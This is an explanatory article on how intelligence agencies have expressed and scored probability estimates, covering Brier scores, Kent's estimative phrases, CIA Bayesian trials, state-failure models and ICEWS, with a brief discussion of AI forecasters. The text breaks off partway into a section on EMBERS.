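# Intelligence agencies and machine-generated probability estimates

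## Intelligence estimates and how probabilities are scored

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats, and write reports for officials who have to act. These officials often ask questions that nobody can answer with certainty, such as whether one country will invade another next year or whether an unmarked building in the desert houses a reactor. An analyst who answers such a question also has to convey how likely the answer is to be right, and agencies have argued since the 1950s over whether to do so in words or in numbers. They have also funded many methods of producing the numbers, including tables of odds, statistical models, forecasting tournaments and markets in which people bet on events. The newest method is the AI forecaster, a language model that outputs a probability for a stated question, usually with the help of search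 tools and a fixed procedure. As of 2026, the best AI forecasters score about as well on public benchmarks as superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters that researchers have identified.

### What agencies write, and for whom

Judgments of this kind reach a president or minister as finished intelligence, the analysed and reviewed reports that an agency sends to decision-makers. Raw reporting, such as an intercepted call or an informant's account, has not been through this process. In the United States, finished intelligence goes to the president and the main national security advisers every day, and their decisions then create new demands for information, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Cycle*. National Intelligence Estimates present the collective judgment of the US intelligence community.

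The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists nine members of that community inside the Department of Defense alone, and the civilian members include the CIA and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them, and its National Intelligence Council prepares joint reports, partly with analysts on loan from the agencies. In November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026), the CIA was reluctant to send people to the council, and bad relations between the CIA and ODNI were disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress.

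ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is a public example of the council's work. The law requires such a report every year, and the council prepared this one with all the member agencies, using information available on 14 March 2026. ODNI (2026) makes several kinds of claim about China and Taiwan within a few lines. It forecasts that during 2026 Beijing "probably will continue" to prepare the ground for unification without a war. It uses the same word in a judgment about the present, that the Chinese military "probably is making steady but uneven progress" on the capabilities it would need to seize the island. It also makes a claim about intentions, that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade the island in 2027.

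*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) lists judgments, forecasts and insights as the three things analysts supply. Readers sometimes confuse them. The Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) turned ODNI's sentence about China's plans into a forecast that China is unlikely to invade by the end of 2027. The ODNI passage gives no probability of an invasion. A government with no plan in March can adopt one by December, and ODNI names things that could influence China's decision, such as Taiwan's politics and the prospect of American intervention.

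Colleagues and managers review a draft before it goes out. ODNI's 2015 directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) also requires each agency to grade reports regularly against common standards, and it provides for a community-wide programme whose findings go to Congress. Most of the standards concern how analysts argue, such as whether they describe their sources and consider alternatives. One calls for analysts to make accurate judgments and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. The directive does not require agencies to record their forecasts and check them against what happened.

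### Probability and confidence

Analytic confidence is an analyst's rating of how good the basis for a judgment is, and it is separate from the probability. For example, an analyst might hear third hand that a general is plotting a coup and, after some thought, put the chance that the rumour is true at 50 percent. A fair coin has the same chance of landing heads, but that estimate is based on long experience with coins, whereas the analyst has almost no basis for the estimate about the rumour.

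Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, found that official definitions of confidence mix up several ideas, and they distinguished three. The first is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far the estimate rests on facts about the case and how far on prior assumptions. The second is the range of reasonable opinion. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, for example, officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. The third is responsiveness, or how far the estimate might move if more information arrived. In a separate article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence is most useful in this last sense. One good source might move the estimate for a rumour to 5 percent or to 95, so it is worth looking for that source before acting, whereas no amount of research will change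 the estimate for a coin toss.

In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden gave President George W. Bush a judgment that combined high probability with low confidence. Reports indicated that the Syrian government was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that he was almost certain the site was part of a weapons programme, but he offered that judgment with low confidence because he could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and he declined to strike.

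The National Intelligence University (2024), the intelligence community's own college, treats near-certainty with low confidence as nonsense. In its invented example, an analyst writes that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then claims low confidence in the judgment. Whether this makes sense depends on what confidence means. If it means the amount of evidence behind a judgment, the combination is coherent. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a doctor who tells a patient that she very probably does not have a rare disease because few people have it. The doctor is nearly certain but has no evidence about this patient. If confidence means resistance to new information, the university has a better case, because near-certainty leaves little room for large swings. An analyst's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow, so if she is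 at 95 percent, there can be at most a one-in-ten chance that she drops to 50 (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95). ICD 203 deals with the confusion by barring a confidence level and a probability from the same sentence.

### The Brier score

Probability estimates can be scored once the outcomes are known, and the usual method comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed how to grade a forecast, which weather forecasters had disputed for more than half a century. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

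Take a forecaster who gives an event 80 percent. If it happens, the error is 0.2 and the score is 0.04. If it does not, the error is 0.8 and the score is 0.64, sixteen times as much. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. The average of those three scores is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can secure by answering 50 percent to everything. Beginners often fare no better: in Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, an account of a talk by Friedman, 85 percent of people would at first have done better to guess by coin flip, though they improved with feedback. (Brier's own formula also counts the squared error on the event's *not* happening, which doubles every figure. Some later studies use that scale, on which a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5.)

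The formula requires a number, but experts often express probabilities in words. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, told a panel in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, as Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported. Even the official definition of "probably" in ICD 203 is a range, from 55 to 80 percent, so a "probably" that comes true could score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20.

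Why square the error? Suppose the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

where the last line comes from adding and subtracting *p*². The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the event, and nothing the forecaster reports can reduce it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*, and it vanishes only when *q* = *p*. A real forecaster does not know *p*, but the algebra works equally well with her own belief in its place: by her own lights, she does best to report what she believes. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from saying so. Retreating to a safe 0.5 raises the expected score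 to 0.25, and puffing the number up to 0.95 raises it to about 0.27.

A rule that penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would encourage them to exaggerate. A forecaster who believed an event had a 70 percent chance of happening would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she reported 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reported certainty.

The argument assumes that a forecaster wants only a low average score. Experts with reputations often want to protect their status, and Tetlock attributes their vagueness to this. He told a Harvard Kennedy School panel that when high-status forecasters give explicit numbers, "the best they can do is tie", and more often they risk losing status.

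### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80 in 100 of the events given a probability of 80 percent should occur. Discrimination is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Tetlock pairs calibration with "resolution", which is closely related to discrimination.) Both skills are easiest to see against a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases.

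In a hypothetical group of 100 unstable governments, 20 fall within a year, matching the base rate of 20 percent. Three forecasters have each given every government a probability of falling.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% for all 100 | 20 fell | 0.160 |
| Bold | 80% for 20 of them, 5% for the other 80 | 16 of the 20 fell, and 4 of the 80 | 0.070 |
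| Timid | 60% for the same 20, 40% for the other 80 | 16 of the 20 fell, and 4 of the 80 | 0.176 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to an official who wants to know which governments to worry about. The bold forecaster is also calibrated, and she picked out most of the governments that fell. The timid forecaster sorted the governments exactly as the bold one did, so his discrimination is as good, but he scores worse than the base-rate forecaster. His fault is easier to fix than the base-rate forecaster's, because a simple formula that pushed his numbers towards the extremes would recover most of what he knows, while no formula can extract a ranking from a hundred identical forecasts.

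Brier scores can mislead when events are rare. If two countries in a hundred suffer a coup in a given year, a forecaster who says 2 percent for every country will score 0.0196, and one who says zero for every country will score 0.02. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50 percent, but neither forecaster has given any warning of which countries are at risk. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the base rate alone would have earned on the same questions, and scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

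Setting the base rate takes judgment, because somebody has to choose the comparable cases. China has not invaded the island of Taiwan in any year since 1949, which suggests a rate of zero. Past crises in which a strong state massed forces near territory it claimed would suggest a different rate, and there is no rule for choosing the right set of cases.

Scoring also requires many forecasts. If an agency gives each of twenty events an 80 percent chance, sixteen should happen, but fourteen would be unremarkable, and fourteen is also the expected number if the true probability is 70 percent. Twenty forecasts are too few to distinguish the two probabilities, and an overseer can learn almost nothing from a single miss at 80 percent. Unlike most weather forecasts, an intelligence warning can also change the outcome. A government may prevent an attack because it was warned, and the warning is then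 scored as an error.

### Accountability, overreliance and contestability

A machine's probability can score well and still cause problems when officials use it in a decision about war or sanctions. The methods agencies tried before language models offer evidence on three questions about those problems.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or office has to explain an estimate and bear consequences for it. When software supplies the number, it is no longer obvious who is accountable. McMahon (2024) argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, from his experience as a US government analyst, that the human analyst must remain answerable and that ICD 203 should make this explicit.

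Overreliance means giving a forecast more weight than its record on that kind of question justifies. For example, a system with an excellent score on elections may have no record on coups. McMahon points to studies in which some office workers using AI tools let the tool's judgment replace their own.

Contestability is the practical ability of an analyst, agency, decision-maker or overseer to challenge an estimate and have the challenge heard. ICD 203 already gives human analysts some of this ability. Agencies should bring significant differences of judgment to their readers' attention, and an analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can, after exhausting her own agency's procedures, complain to an independent ombuds at ODNI, who can open an inquiry. Such a complaint has to identify something specific to dispute, such as a source or an assumption, so an analyst who wants to challenge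 a bare 0.7 from a machine must first find out what produced it.

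## Early attempts to put numbers on estimates, 1950–1980

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that an invasion of Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow, "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had supervised the draft, the Board of National Estimates, replied that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

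Kent then asked the other members of the Board what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He and another member, the lawyer Max Foster, found this worse than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the people who had worked on the sentence together had not understood one another. The Board had already issued 28 estimates, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

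No attack came in 1951, so the lowest estimate on the Board would have received a Brier score of 0.04 and the highest 0.64. Nobody can score the phrase the Board published, because it gives no number.

### Five phrases and their odds

Kent and Foster tried to set fixed meanings for phrases that expressed probability. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but gave up when they saw that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would not infer them from the words. They then started from the numbers and used five grades between certainty and impossibility.

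| Phrase | Central figure | Approximate range with Kent's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | – |
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | – |

Kent's own 65 percent for Yugoslavia falls under "probable". The margins leave a few probabilities, such as 15 percent, without a phrase.

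Kent left "possible" off his scale of odds. He wanted analysts to use the word, without an adjective, when something was neither certain nor impossible and they had too little evidence to estimate its odds. So even the CIA's leading advocate of odds accepted that analysts could not give them for some important questions. "Serious possibility" broke his rule because the adjective hinted at high odds where analysts were supposed to give none.

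Some colleagues wanted to print the chart inside the back cover of every National Intelligence Estimate, and a few offices pasted copies on their walls. Others laughed at it or didn't bother to find out what it was. Foster soon left, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates. In a later headnote to Kent's essay, the CIA's editors wrote that his efforts "did not prevail". In 2015, however, ODNI adapted his chart for the probability scale in ICD 203.

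### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" to sting a little. The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. They liked expressions such as "may well" because an analyst often has grounds for a hint but not for "probably". Their best argument was that a reader who has never seen the table will take "probable" in his usual sense, so a writer who agonises over the choice of word may convey no more than one who aims at the general drift. Kent saw the truth in this, but wrote that he was "not reconciled" to it and deplored it.

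The Yugoslavia estimate was the best evidence for the mathematicians. Vague wording had let a committee approve a sentence without discovering that its members disagreed about whether an attack was likely at all. Kent, who wanted each key judgment to be "unmistakably ours", also thought vagueness protected authors. An analyst who wrote "apparently" or "a serious possibility" could seem to give an estimate while keeping enough distance from it to escape responsibility.

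A survey in the same issue of the CIA's in-house journal gave some support to each camp. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) reported general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. A short list of well-understood words might therefore work, though most of the vocabulary the poets liked had no shared meaning. The poets' point about readers is a good objection to giving ordinary words special definitions. It is a much weaker objection to printing "65 percent" in the text, which Kent's table did not require.

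### How the Bayesian method worked

Kent's table only translated a judgment that an analyst had already reached. In 1967 the CIA began testing a way to calculate the judgment itself using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), traced the idea to experiments at the University of Michigan. Students drew poker chips from one of two boxes, one 60 percent red and the other 40 percent red, and gave odds on which box they had. After 12 red chips and 8 blue, for example, the correct odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the mostly red box, but the students gave odds closer to even than their draws justified. In a second experiment, participants read a series of invented intelligence reports and rated how strongly each one pointed to war. Combined mathematically, their ratings implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but the participants typically estimated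 2 to 1.

If people judge single items well but add them up badly, a formula can do the adding. An analyst first sets starting odds on a hypothesis, such as an attack within a month. For each new item of evidence, she then estimates how likely it would be to appear if an attack were coming, and how likely if not. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

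Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent probability of attack, or odds of 1 to 9, and three reports arrive. She thinks troop movements towards the border are twice as likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't, a recall of reservists 1.5 times as likely, and the foreign minister's departure on a long tour 0.8 times as likely.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability |
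|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.111 | 10% |
| Troops move towards the border | 2 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Reservists recalled | 1.5 | 0.333 | 25% |
| Foreign minister leaves on tour | 0.8 | 0.267 | 21% |

After the first day, the analyst only rates evidence and never has to state how likely an attack is. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), Zlotnick counted this as a psychological advantage because the analyst has no earlier opinion to defend.

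The arithmetic assumes that each item adds new information. If the recall of reservists is just another sign of the same troop movement, the analyst should leave it out, and the answer falls to 15 percent. The starting estimate matters even more. Given the same three reports, an analyst who began at 20 percent would finish at 38, and one who began at 85 would finish at 93.

For the same reason, the Michigan finding about war scenarios is weaker than it appears. Reports about a looming war often overlap, unlike draws of poker chips, which are independent. People who discount the overlap may be right to do so, even though their estimates will seem too cautious compared with the formula's.

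### Cuba, China and the Middle East

The CIA's first completed test replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, weighing whether or not the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The analysis began in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against shipment, since Moscow had never sent such missiles abroad and aerial photography had failed to confirm more than 200 reports of missiles on the island. Each item of evidence received a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. For example, a Cuban official, perhaps Che Guevara, reportedly said that in September Cuba would be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. This and similar hints received a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability rating of 0.5. In the simplest version of the formula, the ratio is raised to the power of the reliability rating, so 1.5 shrinks to about 1.2.

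By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. Zlotnick noted that the September figure supported the estimate the agencies had published that month, and that the rapid shift afterwards would have warned policymakers. The result is suggestive, but the people who rated the evidence in 1967 knew how the crisis had turned out. The result also depended heavily on the starting odds, because the whole Soviet build-up yielded only a few separate units of evidence. Up to mid-September the evidence had multiplied the odds of missiles by about 3.3, so an analyst who began at 3 to 1 against would already have thought missiles slightly more likely than not. Zlotnick recommended running the calculation several times with different ratings and using it as a check on ordinary analysis.

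The next trial was run before the outcome was known, so hindsight could not affect it. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk described the trial in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972). Six senior analysts from six CIA offices gave starting estimates of the probability of an attack, which ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Every week in September they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced it. Each analyst then rated how likely every event on the combined list was if an attack was coming and if it was not, and these ratings were used to calculate a Bayesian estimate. The Soviet Union did not attack. The Bayesian estimate had stayed below the intuitive one all month for five of the six analysts, which in retrospect made it the better forecast, but it had stayed above for the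 analyst who started at 85 percent.

One month of peace is weak evidence of accuracy. Any procedure that lowered the estimates would have looked good, and the six participants rated the same list of events, so their results do not count as six separate tests. Fisk valued the method as "a kind of accounting system" and did not claim that it produced better forecasts. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, an official could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had treated it as a strong sign against war, and could challenge either judgement.

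The CIA's Office of Political Research then used the method in regular reports. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) describes three series, which estimated the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war. Analysts sent in items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the combined list without the contributors' names, and each analyst rated the items alone. One example was an Israeli finance minister's remark that the economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might think this remark 99 percent likely if Israel were planning to attack Syria and 80 percent likely if it were not, which would raise a 10 percent probability of such a plan to 12 percent. Readers received the evidence and a chart of the probabilities, with the spread of opinion among the analysts.

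None of the three wars broke out during the periods covered, so Schweitzer claimed only that the studies had "successfully predicted non-events". He added that the formula's estimates had shifted towards peace sooner than the analysts' intuitive ones. Zlotnick had already explained that such a record shows little about whether a method can warn of surprises, because the status quo usually continues and warning analysts exist for the rare occasions when it does not. To find that out, an agency has to run the method on many current issues and wait for the outcomes.

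Zlotnick also described how the formula could fail shortly before an invasion. By the time troops move towards a small country's border, threats and propaganda have convinced the analyst that the only alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of war. But troop movements are almost as likely if the aim is extreme pressure as if it is invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. He pointed out that conventional analysis, which the agency hoped to improve on, has the same weakness.

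### Officials who asked for odds

Some of the pressure for numbers came from people who read the estimates. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, saw policymaking as a series of complicated bets and wanted the odds from intelligence, according to Marchio's history *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026). His aide Andrew Marshall commissioned three papers with numerical probabilities, on a Sino-Soviet war, on fighting in Cyprus and on Panama. Kissinger wrote comments in the margins and found the papers interesting, "though still in very elementary style".

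Pentagon officials pressed hardest, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which served them, responded. Under General Daniel Graham, who had worked for Kent, the agency printed a version of Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) takes its title from a remark by General Samuel Wilson, a later DIA director, who thought intelligence analysts could be as precise as weather forecasters. In January 1976 DIA began to put percentages in the text of selected reports, along with a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. It surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages and few liked the letters, though with so few replies, enthusiasts may have been overrepresented. That July the agency dropped the letters and began to put percentages on all the major judgments in its Defense Intelligence Notices.

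### The Israeli experiment of 1975

Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, also received numbers, though he had not specifically asked for them. In early 1975 Kissinger was mediating between Israel and Egypt, and he passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Allon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis. He got one from Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) is their recollection of that work.

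Nineteen intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff considered 22 events that might worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. They estimated how likely each event was by the end of the year if the talks succeeded, and under four kinds of failure, including one in which the Americans blamed Israeli rigidity. The three groups gave similar answers, although only the intelligence analysts had access to secret material. The report was less than 2,000 words long.

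The experts agreed that failure would make war more likely. The ministry's director-general looked at the figure for Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." This was shocking to a decision analyst, because a tenth of the losses from an all-out war is enormous. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments had surprised him and made him think again.

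When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they judged its core "profoundly flawed". The experts had said that failed talks would raise the chance of war but leave the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia unchanged. But a war would destabilize both regimes, so anything that made war more likely also made their fall more likely. The experts had apparently answered an easier question, whether failed talks would directly cause a regime to fall.

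This confusion may cause only a small error. Suppose that failure raises the chance of war from 20 percent to 30, and that a regime has a 40 percent chance of falling in a war and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Its overall chance of falling then rises only from 16 percent to 19, an error a minister could tolerate. The confusion is more damaging to the CIA's Bayesian method, which multiplied conditional probabilities together. Zlotnick had encountered it in the Cuban case. President Kennedy was more likely to warn publicly against missiles if they were on their way, so an analyst applying the method mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles after his warnings. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would lower those odds by deterring Moscow.

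### Accuracy, authority and usefulness

The most common objection to numbers was that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. Analysts in DIA's trial raised it, and the CIA's own Bayesians shared the worry. Margins like Kent's and repeated runs like Zlotnick's were partial remedies. Checking the calibration of DIA's percentages would have been a better one, and DIA was producing the material needed to do it. The agency published percentages until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years more, but Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, told Marchio that it did not consistently track how accurate the judgments were.

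Other resistance concerned authority. Kent asked who was going to tell a CIA director that the phrase he had just scribbled on a draft was not allowed. The Bayesian method also weakened analysts' authority, because they no longer decided the conclusion themselves. Schweitzer found that when the charts identified participants by name, some of them occasionally adjusted their ratings to push the result towards the answer they wanted. His office removed the names from the Bayesian lines and gave analysts a separate chart for publishing their hunches under their own names. This made the ratings more honest, but readers could no longer tell which analyst was responsible for which line.

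Numerical estimates probably failed to catch on mainly because people found them of little use. Schweitzer's reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, and he conceded that the procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis. A 1977 CIA study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numerical scales. One CIA analyst took a statistics course, but his office had no interest in what he had learned. According to Marchio, an advisory panel reported in 1980 that the agency made little use of quantitative methods, partly because it valued current reporting so highly, and that nobody was responsible for developing them.

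DIA's use of percentages also depended on a few supporters. The Pentagon official who had pushed hardest for them left in January 1977, and General Wilson left seven months later. Marchio considers these departures among the most important reasons the practice ended, though he has found no definitive explanation in the archives. In 1982 a senior intelligence officer passed Kent's essay to a colleague and remarked that the poets had "returned to the ascendancy".

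## Statistical models of conflict and unrest, 1994–2015

In the 1960s and 1970s, CIA and DIA analysts derived all their probability estimates from human judgments. In 1994 the CIA began funding a project to calculate probabilities by computer from public data, without analysts rating the evidence. According to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent evaluation of the project, Vice President Al Gore had requested it. The CIA hired academics as consultants, named the group the State Failure Task Force, and asked them to identify measurable conditions that precede the collapse of a government's authority.

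### Four variables and two years' warning

*State Failure Task Force Report, Phase III Findings* (Goldstone and Gurr, 2000) reported that the group's models could pick out countries headed for state failure with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force, and its best-known model appeared in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues. The paper counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, each a civil war, a genocide or an "adverse regime change", such as a sharp turn from democracy to dictatorship. Episodes began in only 1.9 percent of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

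Because the events were so rare, the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They had usable data for 117 outbreaks of instability, and they matched each one with three randomly chosen stable countries from the same region and year. If a war began in an African country in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula of the form

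log(odds of instability) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a fact about the country and each *b* is the weight that best separates the unstable countries from the stable ones. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying odds, so each fact works much like a likelihood ratio in the CIA's old Bayesian method. The difference is that past cases supply the multiplier, which an analyst once had to guess.

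The researchers tried many variables, including inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports, and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies split by bitter, winner-take-all factions had about 37 times the odds of instability of full autocracies, although the data were compatible with a range of 13 to 101 times. Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries multiplied the odds by 22, and state discrimination roughly doubled them. More complicated models, including neural networks, did not predict substantially better.

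To get yes-or-no predictions, the researchers ranked the countries by score and set a cutoff where the two error rates were about equal. This cutoff classified 80 percent of the outbreaks and 82 percent of the stable cases correctly. They also tested how well an analyst would have done by using the model each year from 1995 to 2004, with weights estimated only from earlier years, and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries.

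| | Instability two years later | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model would have flagged 18 of the 21 outbreaks. But this was a reconstruction, and the researchers had chosen the model's four variables using data through 2003, so its design already reflected most of the events the imaginary analyst was supposed to forecast.

### The false-alarm problem

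The table also contains 233 false alarms, about 13 for every outbreak the model correctly predicted. The ratio is high because outbreaks are rare.

Suppose an average of 2 percent of 160 countries, or 3.2, become unstable each year. A model with 80 percent sensitivity flags 80 percent of these, or about 2.6. If it also has 80 percent specificity, it wrongly flags 20 percent of the 156.8 countries that stay stable, or about 31. An official receives a list of about 34 countries, of which two or three are real cases, and nothing in the list distinguishes them from the others.

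The odds rule from the Bayesian method gives the same result. A flag is four times as likely for a country that will become unstable as for one that won't (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so it multiplies the starting odds of 2 to 98 by four. The probability rises from 2 percent to about 7.5. An official who hears only that the model is "over 80 percent accurate" could easily take a flag to mean an 80 percent chance of collapse. (A model that predicted stability everywhere would be 98 percent accurate.)

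Raising the threshold for flagging a country increases the share of correct flags a little. In the task force's test, flagging only the riskiest tenth of countries would have caught 14 of the 21 outbreaks and missed seven. That tenth contained roughly 125 country-years, so about 11 percent of the flags would have been right. For half the flags to be right in the simplified case, the model would need a specificity above 98 percent without losing any sensitivity. In the same paper's matched samples, a much higher 87 percent of the cases in the top tenth became unstable, but a quarter of all cases in those samples were outbreaks by design.

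Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth would become unstable within five years, though that estimate also drew on the matched samples and so may be too high. The harm from a false alarm depends on how officials respond to it. An agency could reasonably use a list of 34 countries to decide where to assign more analysts, but the list would be a very poor basis for evacuating embassies.

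### ICEWS and monthly crisis forecasts

The task force used annual statistics, which cannot reflect recent events such as a quarrel between a government and its opposition last month. In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a project to make faster forecasts, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the models that a team at Duke University built for it. The models covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command, including China, India and Fiji, and five kinds of event: rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis. For each country and kind of event, they estimated a probability for each month, up to three months ahead.

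The main new input came from software that read news stories from more than 200 sources and recorded who had done or said what to whom, for example that a government had threatened an opposition group. Over 70 percent of its codings were right, compared with about 80 percent for the best human coders. The team combined counts of these events with election dates, incomes, trade, refugee flows and the number of ethnic groups shut out of power. It used a separate regression for each kind of event it was forecasting, and in most of them the weights could differ between groups of countries. Hostile words between government and opposition raised the estimated risk of rebellion where one or two ethnic groups had no access to power, but had almost no effect where every group had some.

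The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 on data held back from the fitting. Ward and colleagues also reported discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen month with an event had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen month without one. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, where random guessing would score 0.5. These scores are excellent, but the questions were easier than they look because the models forecast whether an insurgency would be under way in a given month, not only whether a new one would begin. Insurgencies last for years, so a forecaster who expected every month to resemble the last would also score well.

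The team acknowledged that tuning the models with the held-back data in mind was a risk, so it ran a cleaner test on insurgencies in the first three months of 2011. The models gave the highest probabilities to India and the Philippines, where Maoist insurgencies were already under way. Nepal was a false alarm. The one miss was an event in Cambodia that the team suspected was a border clash with Thai troops. The test offered little chance to find out whether the models could predict a new insurgency.

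Ward and colleagues also combined the five probabilities into the chance of at least one crisis. If each event has a 25 percent chance, the formula gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. They found that the combined figure forecast too many crises, probably in part because the formula treats the five events as independent. A country with an insurgency is also likely to have a domestic crisis, so the calculation counts the same trouble twice, as the Bayesian method did with overlapping reports.

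ICEWS got its worst publicity during the Arab Spring. Shachtman's *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (2011), published in Wired, reported that US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on models of political unrest, and that apparently none had predicted the uprising in Egypt. The criticism was unfair to ICEWS, which covered only Asia at the time (Predictive Heuristics, *Prediction versus Explanation?*, 2013).

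### EMBERS and dated protest alerts

In 2011 IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, launched the Open Source Indicators programme, which paid competing teams to forecast events such as protests and disease outbreaks from public data. The winning system, EMBERS, came from a group led by Virginia Tech and began sending alerts about ten Latin American countries in November 2012. An alert gave the date and city of an expected protest, which part of the population would join it and why, whether it would turn violent, and a probability. EMBERS sent about 40 alerts a day by email, without human review.

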